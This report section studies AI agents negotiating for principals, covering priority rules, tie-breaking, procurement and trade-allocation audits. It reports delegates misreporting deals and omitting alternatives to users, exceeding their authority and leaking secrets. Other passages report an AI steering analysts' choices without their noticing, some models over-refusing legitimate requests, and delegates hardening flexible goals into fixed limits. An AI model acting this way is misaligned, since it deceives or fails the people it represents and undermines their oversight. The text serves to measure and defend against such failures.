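In the same earlier experiment, agents who had the principal's numbers and used the system's analytical tools got significantly better deals than agents without the tools. The tools made no difference for agents who lacked the numbers. Numbers also make it easier to hold a delegate accountable. If the principal supplies exact scores and the delegate uses different ones, the delegate was careless or dishonest, whereas a delegate given a verbal description could have misread it innocently.

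Because the researchers assigned the preferences, they knew the right answers, which *Project Swap* could only approximate by asking people. But the exercise can't show whether principals describe their own wishes correctly. The error rates also come from students working for a grade, and an AI delegate may be much better at copying a list in the right order.

### What "price matters most" can mean

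Readers could compare the circles that represented each issue's importance in the first Inspire experiment by width or by area. A circle twice as wide as another has four times the area, so a reader comparing widths would split the weight between two such issues 67 to 33, while one comparing areas would split it 80 to 20. The statement "price matters most" is at least as ambiguous, since it has three common meanings.

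A buyer who says that price matters most may mean that price has a large weight, but that a big enough improvement in other terms could still outweigh it. The buyer may also mean that prices usually vary a lot. Suppose the buyer would pay $1,000 to get the goods a week sooner. If the offers differ by up to $6,000 in price and three weeks in delivery, the whole range of delivery dates is worth $3,000, and price carries two thirds of the weight. If prices differ by only $2,000, delivery carries 60% of the weight and becomes more important than price, even though the buyer would still pay $1,000 for each week saved.

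A buyer who is asked for priorities before any offers arrive can't take into account how widely the offers will range. It is better to include the ranges in the question, as in "Which matters more, going from $12,000 to $10,000, or from four weeks to one?"

The third meaning is strict priority, which the lexicographic rule assumes. A buyer who ranks price first but would pay $1,000 more for earlier delivery plainly doesn't mean that.

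The next table uses *Project Swap*'s measure to show how much the interpretation of stated priorities matters. For each rule and each buyer, it gives the number of pairs of deals, out of the ten on the menu, that both rank the same way. Both buyers have correctly told their delegate that price comes first, delivery second and warranty third.

| Buyer's real weights | Lexicographic | Centroid weights | Maximin | Minimax regret |
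|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

The first buyer stated their priorities accurately, but a strict reading of them ranks nine of the ten pairs of deals wrongly. The only pair it ranks correctly is B over D, where B dominates. Checking that the delegate recorded the order of priorities correctly would not catch these errors, but asking the buyer to compare a few sample deals would.

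### Priorities that depend on who asks

A stated priority is a poor basis for a rule if the person would have said something else under slightly different conditions. The beach clean-up experiment showed that the form of a question can matter a lot, and so can an AI system that takes part in the conversation. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, a Russian news report, describes an experiment that Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty specialists in causal data analysis used Claude Code to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand its advisory programme.

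Each analyst made four choices between two defensible options, such as measuring productivity by harvest per hectare or by harvest per unit of cost. A secret coin toss decided which option Claude would favour, and Claude was not allowed to mislead the analyst. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% without Claude's influence, so its advocacy changed roughly 36 of every 100 choices. Analysts who had already stated a view switched 60% of the time when Claude disagreed. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated Claude's arguments as reasons for their choices, but only 15% mentioned that the arguments came from Claude.

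The researchers deliberately strengthened Claude's preferences, so an ordinary delegate might have much less influence. The choices also concerned research methods, and a buyer with a fixed budget may have firmer views about price. Still, the experiment shows a weakness in pre-commitment. If the delegate conducts the interview that produces the priority order, it can influence the order before anyone fixes it. The buyer may then sincerely defend the order as their own, and an audit of the signed deal would find nothing wrong.

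A principal can reduce this risk by filling in a form that the delegate didn't write, before discussing the purchase with it. The principal can also answer the same questions a few days later, with the issues listed in a different order. If the answers change, the principal has no settled ranking to give, and a strict priority rule would only hide that.

People's existing writing is another source of information about their priorities, with the advantage that no delegate prompted it. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues gave GPT-5 people's past reviews and descriptions of products and books, and had it predict what they would choose. Across six datasets from Amazon and Goodreads, GPT-5 did about as well as a standard recommendation system trained on around a million recorded interactions. The likes and dislikes a model extracted from the reviews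 predicted choices as well as the full text did.

People's own words carry a lot of information about what they will choose. Reviews can show that a reader likes long historical novels, but they rarely show trade-offs, such as how much delay a buyer would accept for a lower price. A firm's old emails might, and someone could then use them to draft a priority order for the principal to approve before bargaining begins.

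### When another question is worth asking

A delegate could question the principal during the negotiation instead of relying on a default. In *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation During Negotiation*, Baarslag and Gerding (2015) describe a delegate that decides at every stage how much more information to get from the user, given the burden of answering. Combined with well-known negotiation strategies, their method significantly outperformed other ways of choosing questions.

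The method builds on Pandora's rule, a result about searching through closed boxes when opening each one has a cost. For each possible deal, the delegate works out a threshold at which the expected gain from asking about that deal equals the cost of asking. It asks about the deal with the highest threshold first, and stops once it knows of a deal worth more than every remaining threshold.

For example, suppose the user could value an offer anywhere from 40 to 80 points, with every value equally likely. If *z* is the value of the best deal known so far, the expected gain from asking is (80 − *z*)²/80. If asking loses the user 1 point, the threshold is about 71, so the delegate should ask unless it already has a deal worth more than that. If asking loses the user 5 points, the threshold falls to 60.

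*Project Swap*'s finding about missing information supports asking users for more of it, and researchers have made negotiating with incomplete preferences a standard task. *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League* describes a 2020 competition in which software agents started with a partial ranking of the outcomes and could ask their user for more at a penalty. But the rule-based approach has merit when a good default is available.

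On the five-deal menu, if every weighting that fits the ranking is equally likely, signing B, the centroid choice, leaves the buyer an average of only 3.2 points below their best deal. Questions about weights can therefore add at most 3.2 points on average. Asking whether the buyer prefers A or B, and signing the preferred deal, adds about 2.1 points, while asking about B and C instead adds about 1.1. If the effort of answering a question offsets 1.5 points of gain, only the question about A and B is worth asking.

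These figures assume that the buyer answers correctly. Suppose instead that the answer about A and B is equally likely to be wrong however far apart the two deals are. If it is wrong more than about 26% of the time, the delegate does better to skip the question and sign B. A delegate that guessed the answer itself, and was wrong on 39% of pairs as in *Project Swap*, would leave the buyer about a point worse off than the default. Real mistakes probably do less damage, because people and delegates are most likely to get a pair wrong when the two deals are nearly equal in value.

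Pandora's rule requires even more of the user, who must give an exact value for each deal. A buyer without settled trade-offs has no such values.

A disloyal delegate can also steer the outcome through the questions it asks. If it wants to sell C, it can ask the buyer to choose between B and C without mentioning A. About 29% of buyers would choose C and the rest would get B, although 31% of buyers would have preferred A to B. The principal can prevent this by setting the questions when it sets the rule. For instance, it could require the delegate to ask about any deal that might be worth at least 10 points more than the one the rule picks. On this menu, where centroid weights pick B, the delegate would have to ask about both A and C.

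## Experiments with AI delegates in negotiation

No published experiment appears to have bound an AI negotiator to a lexicographic, maximin or minimax-regret rule and measured the deals it agreed to. But researchers have run many experiments on delegates without such a rule, and a few on whether models follow rules when they choose from a fixed list. These experiments give some idea of the behavior a tie-breaking rule would replace, and how reliably a model would apply one.

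Most of the experiments give the delegate or its user exact preferences so that the researchers can score every outcome. Exact preferences also remove the vagueness that creates slack. A delegate that does badly in these tests has failed at what should be the easier job, since its instructions already determine which deal is better.

### Delegates without a rule

In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, AI delegates either schedule a meeting for a user or buy a single product. For meetings, the delegate knows how much the user likes each time slot, and the other side's preferences are the exact reverse. For purchases, the delegate knows the most the user would pay and tries to pay less. Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash over at most ten rounds, always against a counterpart running on Gemini 3 Flash.

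The delegates completed nearly every task but left much of the available value to the other side. On a scale where 0 is the counterpart's ideal deal and 1 is the user's, all four models scored at or near 0 on purchases, paying close to the user's maximum. They did better on meetings but still averaged below the midpoint. Telling the delegates to check every source and push for the best outcome raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 on meetings and 0.12 on purchases, but barely helped GPT-4.1. Models newer than the four tested may do better.

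Microsoft also compared each delegate's steps with those of a simple, competent procedure. In 95% of purchases, GPT-4.1 got a poor price after doing little to prepare or bargain. In roughly 90% of purchases, the other three models bargained diligently but still got a poor price.

A fixed tie-breaking rule would not have prevented these results, because it can only choose among offers a delegate already has. According to Microsoft, delegates in an earlier simulated marketplace accepted the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time, which would leave a rule with only one proposal to consider.

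Negotiators can miss even more good deals when a contract has several issues. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two families of models negotiate 160 job offers and supply contracts. Each contract had five issues with five levels, so the researchers could score all 3,125 possible deals. The models reached 154 agreements (96%), but only one was efficient, meaning no other deal would have helped one side without hurting the other. In every negotiation, both sides wanted the same thing on one issue, but 77% of the agreements didn't include it. A random draw from the deals acceptable to both sides would have done about as well on both measures.

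### How much the model and the instructions matter

The delegates in Project Deal worked from real people's vague instructions. In the version of the market that counted, Anthropic's 69 delegates made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel versions, Anthropic randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

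Some participants asked their delegates to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. The delegates could follow instructions, though. When one participant asked for the style of a down-on-his-luck cowboy, the delegate kept it up throughout.

Instructions mattered much more in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), which tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 simulated supply negotiations. The level of patience set in the prompt accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides split the gains. The difference may arise because patience bears on a specific decision, when to accept, whereas "negotiate hard" leaves the delegate to work out what to do. If so, a precise tie-breaking rule is more likely to change a delegate's behaviour than a general request for loyalty.

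Without such an instruction, the choice of AI company can affect how buyers and sellers split the gains. When both sides used models from the same company, buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

### When the order of the options decides

A delegate with no rule for close calls may settle them by something irrelevant, such as which option it reads first. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) cites research by Allouah and colleagues documenting systematic biases in how AI agents shop. Microsoft's 93% figure reflects an extreme order effect, although a delegate that accepts the first proposal may never have compared it with any other.

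Outside shopping, *TandemBench* (2026) tests models on choosing a plan for a team. Across its ten general-purpose models, moving the right answer within the list typically changed accuracy by about 7 percentage points between the best and worst positions. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that writing the same table differently changed many of every model's decisions but left overall accuracy almost the same. Among models that give a probability for each option, the least confident decisions changed most often.

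These tasks had right answers, but the buyer's instructions favour none of A, B, C and E, so order could matter more in that choice. A seller that can influence where its offer appears would then have some control over the result. The principal can test for an order effect by giving the delegate the same menu in several orders.

### Loyalty when the counterpart presses

A counterpart can also put pressure on the delegate directly. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) presents PrincipalBench, a set of 75 conversations in which the counterpart may probe, flatter or invent deadlines. In one example, the delegate represents a car seller who will accept no less than $12,000. The delegate gives in after the buyer offers $11,500 in cash and says there are two other cars to see that afternoon.

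Li and Shi ran 13 models on 36 of the conversations, five times each under three sets of instructions. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of cases, three failed in 54% to 75%, and one fell in between. The three worst models mostly failed by being too defensive: they refused or neglected a legitimate request in 67% of conversations and leaked a secret in 3%. The figures for the nine better models were 14% and 12%, and their leak rate rose to 18% on 24 new conversations. These totals combine several kinds of failure, so they don't show how often a delegate would abandon a stated priority under pressure.

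Li and Shi also wrote seven rules for loyal behaviour, in order of priority, for the delegate's prompt. They found that measures against either leaking or unnecessary refusals tended to increase the other. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tried the same prompt on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, in a different set of negotiations. With the prompt, the model committed fewer breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%.

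### Whether models follow a stated rule

In one case from *Agentic Commerce World* (2026), a simulated market for AI buyers and sellers, the buyer's instructions closely resembled a lexicographic rule. They set a maximum price of $140 and a minimum warranty of 12 months, and then put quality first. Two products qualified, both with 24 months of warranty. One cost $91 and scored 82 for quality, and the other cost $108 and scored 96. Claude Sonnet 5 bought the cheaper one, breaking the priority order with only two options left to compare. A check of the price and warranty limits alone would have passed the purchase. A single case doesn't give an error rate.

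A larger experiment tests whether models recognize when incomplete preferences are enough to settle a choice. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave models problems such as choosing an apartment for a group that had left one comparison open. If the same apartment is best however the group settles that comparison, the model should choose it. If the best apartment depends on the comparison, the model should ask. If no apartment meets the requirements, it should propose the smallest permitted change to them. An exact solver supplied the correct answers. The table shows how often each model made the right kind of decision on 2,160 problems.

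| What the prompt specified | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 92.6% | 85.7% | 92.1% |
| Exact contents of the answer | 94.6% | 90.6% | 95.8% |
| Exact contents and supporting evidence | 97.6% | 94.2% | 97.0% |

Being more specific about the answer improved the decisions, which is a good reason to have a delegate write out each deal's scores before it chooses. On a larger set of 4,320 problems with the original instructions, GPT-6 Astra made 321 errors, 303 of them on problems where it should simply have acted. A delegate with this habit might keep asking its principal questions that a tie-breaking rule had already answered. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, likewise found that leading models systematically fail to distinguish problems that have a determined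 answer from those that don't.

Stating a rule does not always help a model follow it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) describes three models playing poker with different prompts, one of which contained the rule for good play. That prompt did not reliably produce more rule-following than the others in any of the models. Haiku's main problem seems to have been applying the rule rather than knowing it. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), AI agents took noisy measurements of several candidates and then picked one. Six planned comparisons tested whether a clearer history or an explicit selection rule would help, and only one result remained significant after statistical correction. The rule improved DeepSeek V3.1's final pick, but the gain came from which candidates it had measured. It picked the candidate with the highest average 86% of the time with the rule and 90% without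 it.

Both tasks are harder than applying a tie-breaking rule to a finished table of scores, because the agent must first estimate the numbers the rule uses. A negotiator has the same problem when it must judge a warranty's quality, but not when it only compares prices.

Models follow a lottery well when they have a source of random numbers. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), frontier models had to take a named action with a stated probability. In 1,066 to 1,076 of 1,080 decisions, each model took the action if the random number was below that probability. In the rest, they took the action if the number was at least one minus the probability, which gives the same odds.

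A disloyal delegate could exploit that otherwise harmless variation. If it could choose which end of the list of A, B, C and E to read from after seeing the draw, it could raise A's chance from 25% to 50%. This is another reason to fix the order of the list in advance.

### A model compared with a program

Liu's SovereignNegotiation-Bench provides the closest comparison between models and a program that follows fixed rules. Its 1,764 scenarios include a disputed refund and the sale of a bicycle. Each scenario gives the delegate its principal's limit and specifies which offers it may accept alone and which offers and documents need approval. The counterpart's concessions also follow a fixed program. A delegate succeeds if it reaches the right outcome without accepting a deal below the limit, exceeding its authority or revealing a secret.

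Liu tested 17 open models on 1,435 of the scenarios. The table compares three of the models with a program that shares useful evidence, appeals when the other side claims an offer is final, and asks for approval when it should.

| Delegate | Succeeded | Reached a deal | Revealed the limit | Exceeded its authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful program | 92% | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| Same program, but states its limit | 0% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
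| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the best model | 75% | 82% | 2% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 53% | 18% | 13% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 6% | 44% | 80% | 20% |

The comparison favours the program because Liu wrote it knowing how the benchmark generates its scenarios. Liu also ran the models with little or no extended reasoning and did not test the leading commercial ones. The gap would probably be smaller for a current frontier model.

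Liu then combined the two approaches by adding a code check to Qwen3.5-9B's binding actions. The check stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements, but the model still revealed secrets in its messages, and its overall success rate did not rise significantly. This further supports running the final choice as a separate program, although the principal can't rely on that program to keep secrets out of the model's messages.

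Using a program for the final choice also makes an audit easier to interpret. If a model misapplied a tie-breaking rule 2.4% of the time, which was GPT-6 Astra's lowest error rate in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, an audit of 60 contracts would have a 77% chance of finding at least one honest mistake. The auditor would then have to distinguish that mistake from a disloyal choice. A tested program doesn't make such mistakes, so a mismatch would point to altered inputs, altered code or a contract that the program did not choose.

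The missing experiment on tie-breaking rules would be fairly simple. The buyer's five deals form 26 menus of at least two deals, and a program can compute which deal each rule picks from each menu. Researchers could show a model each menu in several orders and count its errors, then repeat the test in live negotiations, where the model also has to gather the offers. Comparing the two error rates would show whether bargaining interferes with a rule that the model can apply correctly when given the menu.

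### What changes when the user is present

Principals often stay involved while their delegates negotiate. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, measured the effect of this involvement with a test called PRESENT. They ran each pairing of seven bargaining games and eight models 100 times with a user and 100 times without, for 11,200 runs in total. When a user was present, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, the delegate could ask questions and needed consent before closing a deal. In the other runs, it was given written preferences.

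The table also includes extra runs with less active users.

| User's role | Change in payout | Misbehaviour towards the user | Misbehaviour towards the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user | – | – | 2.6% |
| Replies only with a neutral message | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Gives guidance only at the start | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

The average gain of 13.7% came mostly from simple games. Payouts rose by 36% when the parties bargained over one price and by 26% when they split $100. Payouts did not change significantly in the two games most like a contract with several issues, where the parties divided several kinds of goods. The delegates generally became firmer when a user was present, but firmness doesn't help them find trades that benefit both sides.

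Most of the misbehaviour towards users was misreporting, which occurred in 13% of runs. Pan and colleagues count a delegate as misreporting when it contradicts the record of the negotiation or omits an important alternative. Omitting an important alternative is the same act as leaving C off the buyer's menu, though the results don't show how much of the 13% it makes up. The models differed widely, with Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaving towards its user in 50% of runs and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%. Without Haiku, the average would be about 9%.

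In further runs with four of the models, removing the consent step reduced misbehaviour towards users from 13.4% to 4.3%. A delegate describes the proposed deal when it asks for consent, which gives it another chance to misreport. Letting the user read the whole negotiation did not reduce the rate, which was 13.9%. A principal who approves deals from the delegate's summary may therefore be relying on the least trustworthy part of the process.

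### Soft preferences presented as hard limits

Pan and colleagues also measured what they call preference hardening, where a delegate tells the counterpart that a flexible preference is a fixed requirement. GPT-5.6 Sol marked each turn in the transcripts where this happened, and a run counted if it had at least one such turn. Preference hardening occurred in 2.92% of runs without a user and 17.35% of runs with one. In one run, the user described a goal as "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and told the delegate not to invent a stricter limit, but the delegate told the counterpart that the target was non-negotiable.

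A designer makes a similar change when turning "price matters most" into a strict price-first order. A delegate, however, may be bluffing about its limits while still choosing by the user's real preferences, so Pan and colleagues treat hardening as a possible bargaining tactic and leave it out of their misbehaviour figures.

The correlation between hardening and payout was only 0.08, so there was little evidence that hardening worked as a tactic. It could also remove possible deals. If the buyer's delegate says that a price score of 90 is non-negotiable, the seller has no reason to offer B or C, and a tie-breaking rule that would have picked one of them can't be applied.

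### Whether misbehaviour shows in the outcome

A user who sees only the payout from a signed deal cannot reliably tell whether the delegate misbehaved. In PRESENT, the correlation between a delegate's misbehaviour and its own payout was close to zero, and for misreporting it was 0.03.

Project Deal's participants also had trouble noticing worse results. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily occur by chance.

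Liu's check of the full record found that 48% of the 13,755 agreements reached by the 17 models involved at least one breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Models that closed more deals tended to be more faithful overall, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The rate of agreement is therefore a reasonable guide to which model to use, but it is of very little use for judging whether a particular deal is free of breaches.

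The checks in SovereignNegotiation-Bench are deterministic, so anyone who runs them on the same log gets the same result. The program compares the agreed terms with the principal's limit and checks for an approval wherever the delegate needed one. It detects leaks by searching the delegate's messages for distinctive details that Liu planted in the instructions, such as an account balance. It counts the limit as revealed if the number appears in a sentence with wording such as "the lowest we can accept".

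Because the log records every change to the instructions, the checks also detect delegates that follow an outdated version. In some scenarios the principal tightened the limit during the negotiation, and 13% of the agreements reached afterwards met only the old limit. An auditor of a tie-breaking rule would need the same kind of record to know which version of the rule applied. The leak checks, however, miss secrets that the delegate paraphrases or reveals through its pattern of concessions.

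### The limits of AI judges and simulated users

An AI judge can detect things that are hard to define in code, such as an unsupported claim of urgency, but it also makes mistakes. Pan and colleagues compared four candidate judges with one researcher's labels for 229 turns from 20 negotiations. For whole negotiations, GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 score of 0.84 and GPT-5.6 Terra had 0.58. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect judge scores 1. A different choice of judge could therefore have produced quite different rates.

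False alarms matter most when misbehaviour is rare. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of honest negotiations, those errors would account for most of the 2.6% rate that PRESENT found without a user. The difference between negotiations with and without a user is more reliable, as long as the judge errs equally often in both. Negotiations with a user were longer, which gives a judge more text to flag, but the rate of misbehaviour towards counterparts was still 2 percentage points higher with a user after Pan and colleagues adjusted for length.

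A judge that reads only the transcript, like an auditor who sees only the contract, also can't tell whether a misreport was careless or disloyal. *LiveMACE* (2026) tests trading agents that are given rules in order of priority. It checks an agent's trades against the rules, while an AI judge rates how well the agent's reasoning reflects them. Scoring the two separately is useful because an agent could explain the priority order perfectly and then trade against it.

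Simulated users let researchers repeat the same negotiation hundreds of times and score the result exactly. But the size of an effect can depend on which model plays the user. Pan and colleagues tested three models as the user in the game of splitting $100. The user's presence raised payouts by about 25% when GPT-5.6 Terra played the user and 11% when Claude Sonnet 5 did.

A simulated user also can't show whether a real person would spot a misreport, regret a deal or have stated the wrong priorities. The users in PRESENT had exact scoring formulas, so there were no unranked deals for a delegate to exploit. Measuring slack would require users with deliberately vague instructions and a separate record of what they want, similar to the book rankings in *Project Swap*.

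### What sellers can learn from a delegate

A buyer's description of itself can reveal how much it would pay, even if it never mentions a number. Alavi and Nozari ran 720 conversations in which a delegate shopped for headphones on behalf of one of six invented consumers, from a graduate student who could afford about $50 to an audiophile who would spend $500. The delegate got either a description of the consumer with no price, or a maximum budget and instructions to keep it confidential. Another AI then read the conversation with the seller and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

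With a description, the estimate rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar the consumer was willing to pay, and the average error was $48. With a confidential budget, it rose by only 21 cents per dollar, and the average error was $92. Removing the consumer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the transcripts lowered the description figure only to 93 cents per dollar, because the delegate's questions still revealed information about the consumer. For instance, a delegate acting for the student asked whether slightly better headphones were worth another $40.

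Alavi and Nozari used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the buyer, the seller and the AI that made the estimates. A model may be unusually good at reading its own behaviour, so a seller using a different model might learn less. The researchers also assigned the six budgets themselves, so the experiment shows that a reader can recover the intended budget from the conversation, but not what real students or audiophiles would pay.

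Secrecy instructions don't solve the problem either. The models in Liu's tests stated their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a rental negotiation in which GPT-5.5 revealed the user's budget and lease constraints. They also trained three small models against an AI opponent that tried to infer secrets from their replies. This reduced leakage in single exchanges by 31 to 44 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter models.

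When Liu's careful program added one sentence stating its limit, its average share of the available gain fell from 70% to zero. Liu had programmed the counterpart to exploit that information fully, which current AI negotiators often fail to do, so the loss is closer to a worst case than to what a buyer should expect today.

A buyer with a tie-breaking rule may need to keep the order of its priorities as secret as its maximum price. In the *Mind or Message?* negotiations, an AI that had only read the transcript identified a party's most important issue 54% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess. Some of the negotiators were told to be honest about their priorities, so a more guarded delegate might reveal less. But a seller that correctly guesses that the buyer ranks price first can design an offer like (91, 0, 0), even if the buyer's rule remains sealed.

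## Fixed rules in procurement, securities trading and agent commerce

Government buyers and investment managers have long worked under rules that resemble a tie-breaking rule for an AI negotiator. The US government has a published rule for choosing between equal bids, and many investment firms require managers to decide, before placing a trade, which clients will share it. Developers of AI shopping agents have begun to add controls too, but most of these limit an agent's spending and let it choose freely within that limit.

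### Equal bids for government contracts

When a US agency buys by sealed bidding, sellers submit bids by a deadline, an official opens them in public, and the contract normally goes to the cheapest bid that meets the stated requirements. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, also covers low bids that are "equal in all respects". Under the rewritten Part 14, published as *FAR Overhaul*, the contracting officer must prefer bidders in this order:

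1. Small businesses that are also "labor surplus area concerns", meaning firms that will do much of the work in places with high unemployment.
2. Other small businesses.
3. All other businesses.

If two or more bidders are still tied, the officer draws lots among them. At least three people must witness the drawing, and their names and addresses go in the contract file. The tied bidders may attend if time permits. A firm that wins through the priority order must agree in writing to perform the contract under the circumstances that earned it priority, so a firm that won by promising to work in a high-unemployment area can't do the work elsewhere.

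Agencies already use this text, although it isn't yet a final regulation. According to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), virtually all agencies have adopted the rewritten parts as official departures from the old rules, and the government formally proposed the new Part 14 on September 18, 2026. In November, a White House budget official quoted in MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026) described the overhaul as "in the middle of being completed". The older codified rule, *14.408-6 Equal low bids* (2026), has the same priority order and drawing, so tied bidders should get the same result under either.

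This is a lexicographic rule followed by a lottery, but it applies only to true ties. The officer may consider only price and price-related factors, so two qualifying bids at the same price are equally good by the government's own measure, and either bidder could have won by bidding a cent less. The buyer's deals A, B, C and E are unranked rather than tied. The federal order also ranks bidders, not contract terms, so a delegate can't use it to decide how much delay a lower price is worth.

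In sealed bidding, the agency settles that trade-off earlier, when it writes its requirements. The officer must reject any bid that doesn't meet them or that misses the delivery schedule, and then compares the rest on price. The delivery and warranty minimums in the earlier example work the same way: B wins on price, and C gets no credit for its much better warranty. The officer therefore has little room to trade one issue against another, but the agency gives up any extra quality that would have been worth the price.

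### A record of every bid

Under the federal procedure, an auditor has nearly everything needed to repeat the choice. Officials lock the bids away until the deadline, open them in public, and read them aloud if practical. They prepare a summary of the bids for public inspection and keep the originals of rejected ones. Classified purchases are an exception. Agencies also may not set requirements that unduly limit the number of bidders, which would be another way to exclude a good offer.

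An official can still remove a bid if they find that the bidder is unfit to do the work or that its prices are unreasonable. But the agency must give an excluded low bidder the reason in writing or electronically, so at least one party has both the information and the motive to complain. The FAR also restricts changes after the opening, when a bidder could look at its rivals' prices and claim a mistake in order to change its own. The head of the agency must approve any correction that moves a bid ahead of a lower one, and both the mistake and the intended bid must be obvious from the bid documents.

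This record is possible partly because nobody bargains. The invitation must state that the agency will evaluate bids without discussions, whereas a principal hires a negotiator to have discussions. The FAR's two-step version is closer to an AI negotiator's job. Sellers first submit technical proposals without prices, and the officer may discuss each proposal with its seller. Those with acceptable proposals then submit sealed prices, and the officer picks the winner by the usual rule.

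A firm could divide its AI delegate's work in the same way, letting the delegate negotiate delivery and warranty terms before a program opens the prices and applies the rule. The delegate could still reject a good seller in the first step. The federal procedure limits this power by requiring the officer to tell rejected sellers why promptly and to explain more fully if they ask in writing.

Because the equal-bid rule is public, bidders can plan for it. A small firm that correctly guesses a large rival's price can match it and win the tie, though the rival can prevent this by bidding a cent less. Collusion is a more serious problem. Several large firms could agree to submit the same high price and split the contracts through the drawing, without paying one another to lose. This would fail if a small business took part, because the priority order would make that firm win every time. The FAR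 allows an agency to cancel an invitation after finding collusive bids.

Parties can also dispute where a published rule applies. In a protest excerpted in Wifcon's *FAR 14.408*, an agency used the rule to draw lots between equally priced quotes. Vetcorp objected that the rule covers only sealed bids, and that a separate 10% price preference for small businesses in certain disadvantaged areas should have broken the tie in its favour. A principal with more than one rule should say in advance which purchases each one covers.

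### Cherry-picking winning trades

An investment adviser with many clients may buy a security in one block and then divide it among their accounts. Several ways of dividing it may be consistent with the clients' instructions, so the adviser can choose among them. An adviser who cherry-picks waits to see how trades perform, then assigns the profitable trades to favoured accounts and the losing ones to others.

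Suppose an adviser makes two $10,000 purchases for two clients with equal claims, and by the end of the day one purchase has gained $200 and the other has lost $200. If the adviser had decided beforehand to split both purchases equally, each client would have broken even. An adviser who decides afterwards can give one client the whole gain and the other the whole loss, and each purchase may still look suitable for the client who received it.

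The usual remedy is for the adviser to write down, before placing the order, which accounts are taking part and each one's share. The adviser still judges who should get what, but can't base that judgement on how the price moves that day. A tie-breaking rule is stricter because it fixes how the delegate must choose as well as when. An AI delegate that picked its own rule before bargaining could still pick one that tends to favour a particular seller, so the principal should set the rule.

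### How regulators detected it

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) looks for cherry-picking in trading records. According to DLA Piper's *SEC targets investment adviser cherry picking* (2025), warning signs include a delay between buying a block and assigning it to accounts, and a disproportionate share of profitable trades in the adviser's own accounts.

The SEC's first case from its data-driven search for cherry-picking was against Mark Welhouse, the owner of a Wisconsin advisory firm. The SEC alleged that he kept options trades that rose during the day and gave clients trades that fell. JD Supra reports that the analysis covered 35 months of trades. The table compares this case with an April 2016 action described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Counterarguments to SEC Statistical Analysis in Enforcement Actions and Inquiries* (2017) and with the SEC (2024) complaint against Ken Leech,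 a former co-chief investment officer of Western Asset Management.

| Case | Favoured accounts on the first day | Other accounts on the first day | The SEC's test against chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welhouse | Average gain of 6.28% | Average loss of 5.05% | A simulation run a million times |
| April 2016 action | Average gain of 0.26% | Average loss of 1.02% | Less than one in a million |
| Leech | Net gains of hundreds of millions of dollars | Net losses of hundreds of millions of dollars | Less than one in a trillion |

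A simulation can test whether chance could explain the favoured accounts' results by dividing the same trades among the accounts at random many times and counting how often the favoured accounts do at least as well as they actually did. If first-day returns are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the April 2016 action about 8% of the time with ten trades on each side. With about 110 trades on each side, that falls to about once in a million.

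Ruling out chance doesn't prove dishonesty, because an honest manager may give riskier trades to a client with a bolder strategy, and that client's results will then differ for a legitimate reason. CLS Blue Sky Blog describes the SEC's inference of intent from statistics as novel. The SEC's case is stronger when the timing also looks suspicious. An investigator could compare trades the manager assigned promptly with those assigned late in the day. If the favoured accounts do better only on the late ones, hindsight is a more likely explanation than strategy.

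### The Leech case

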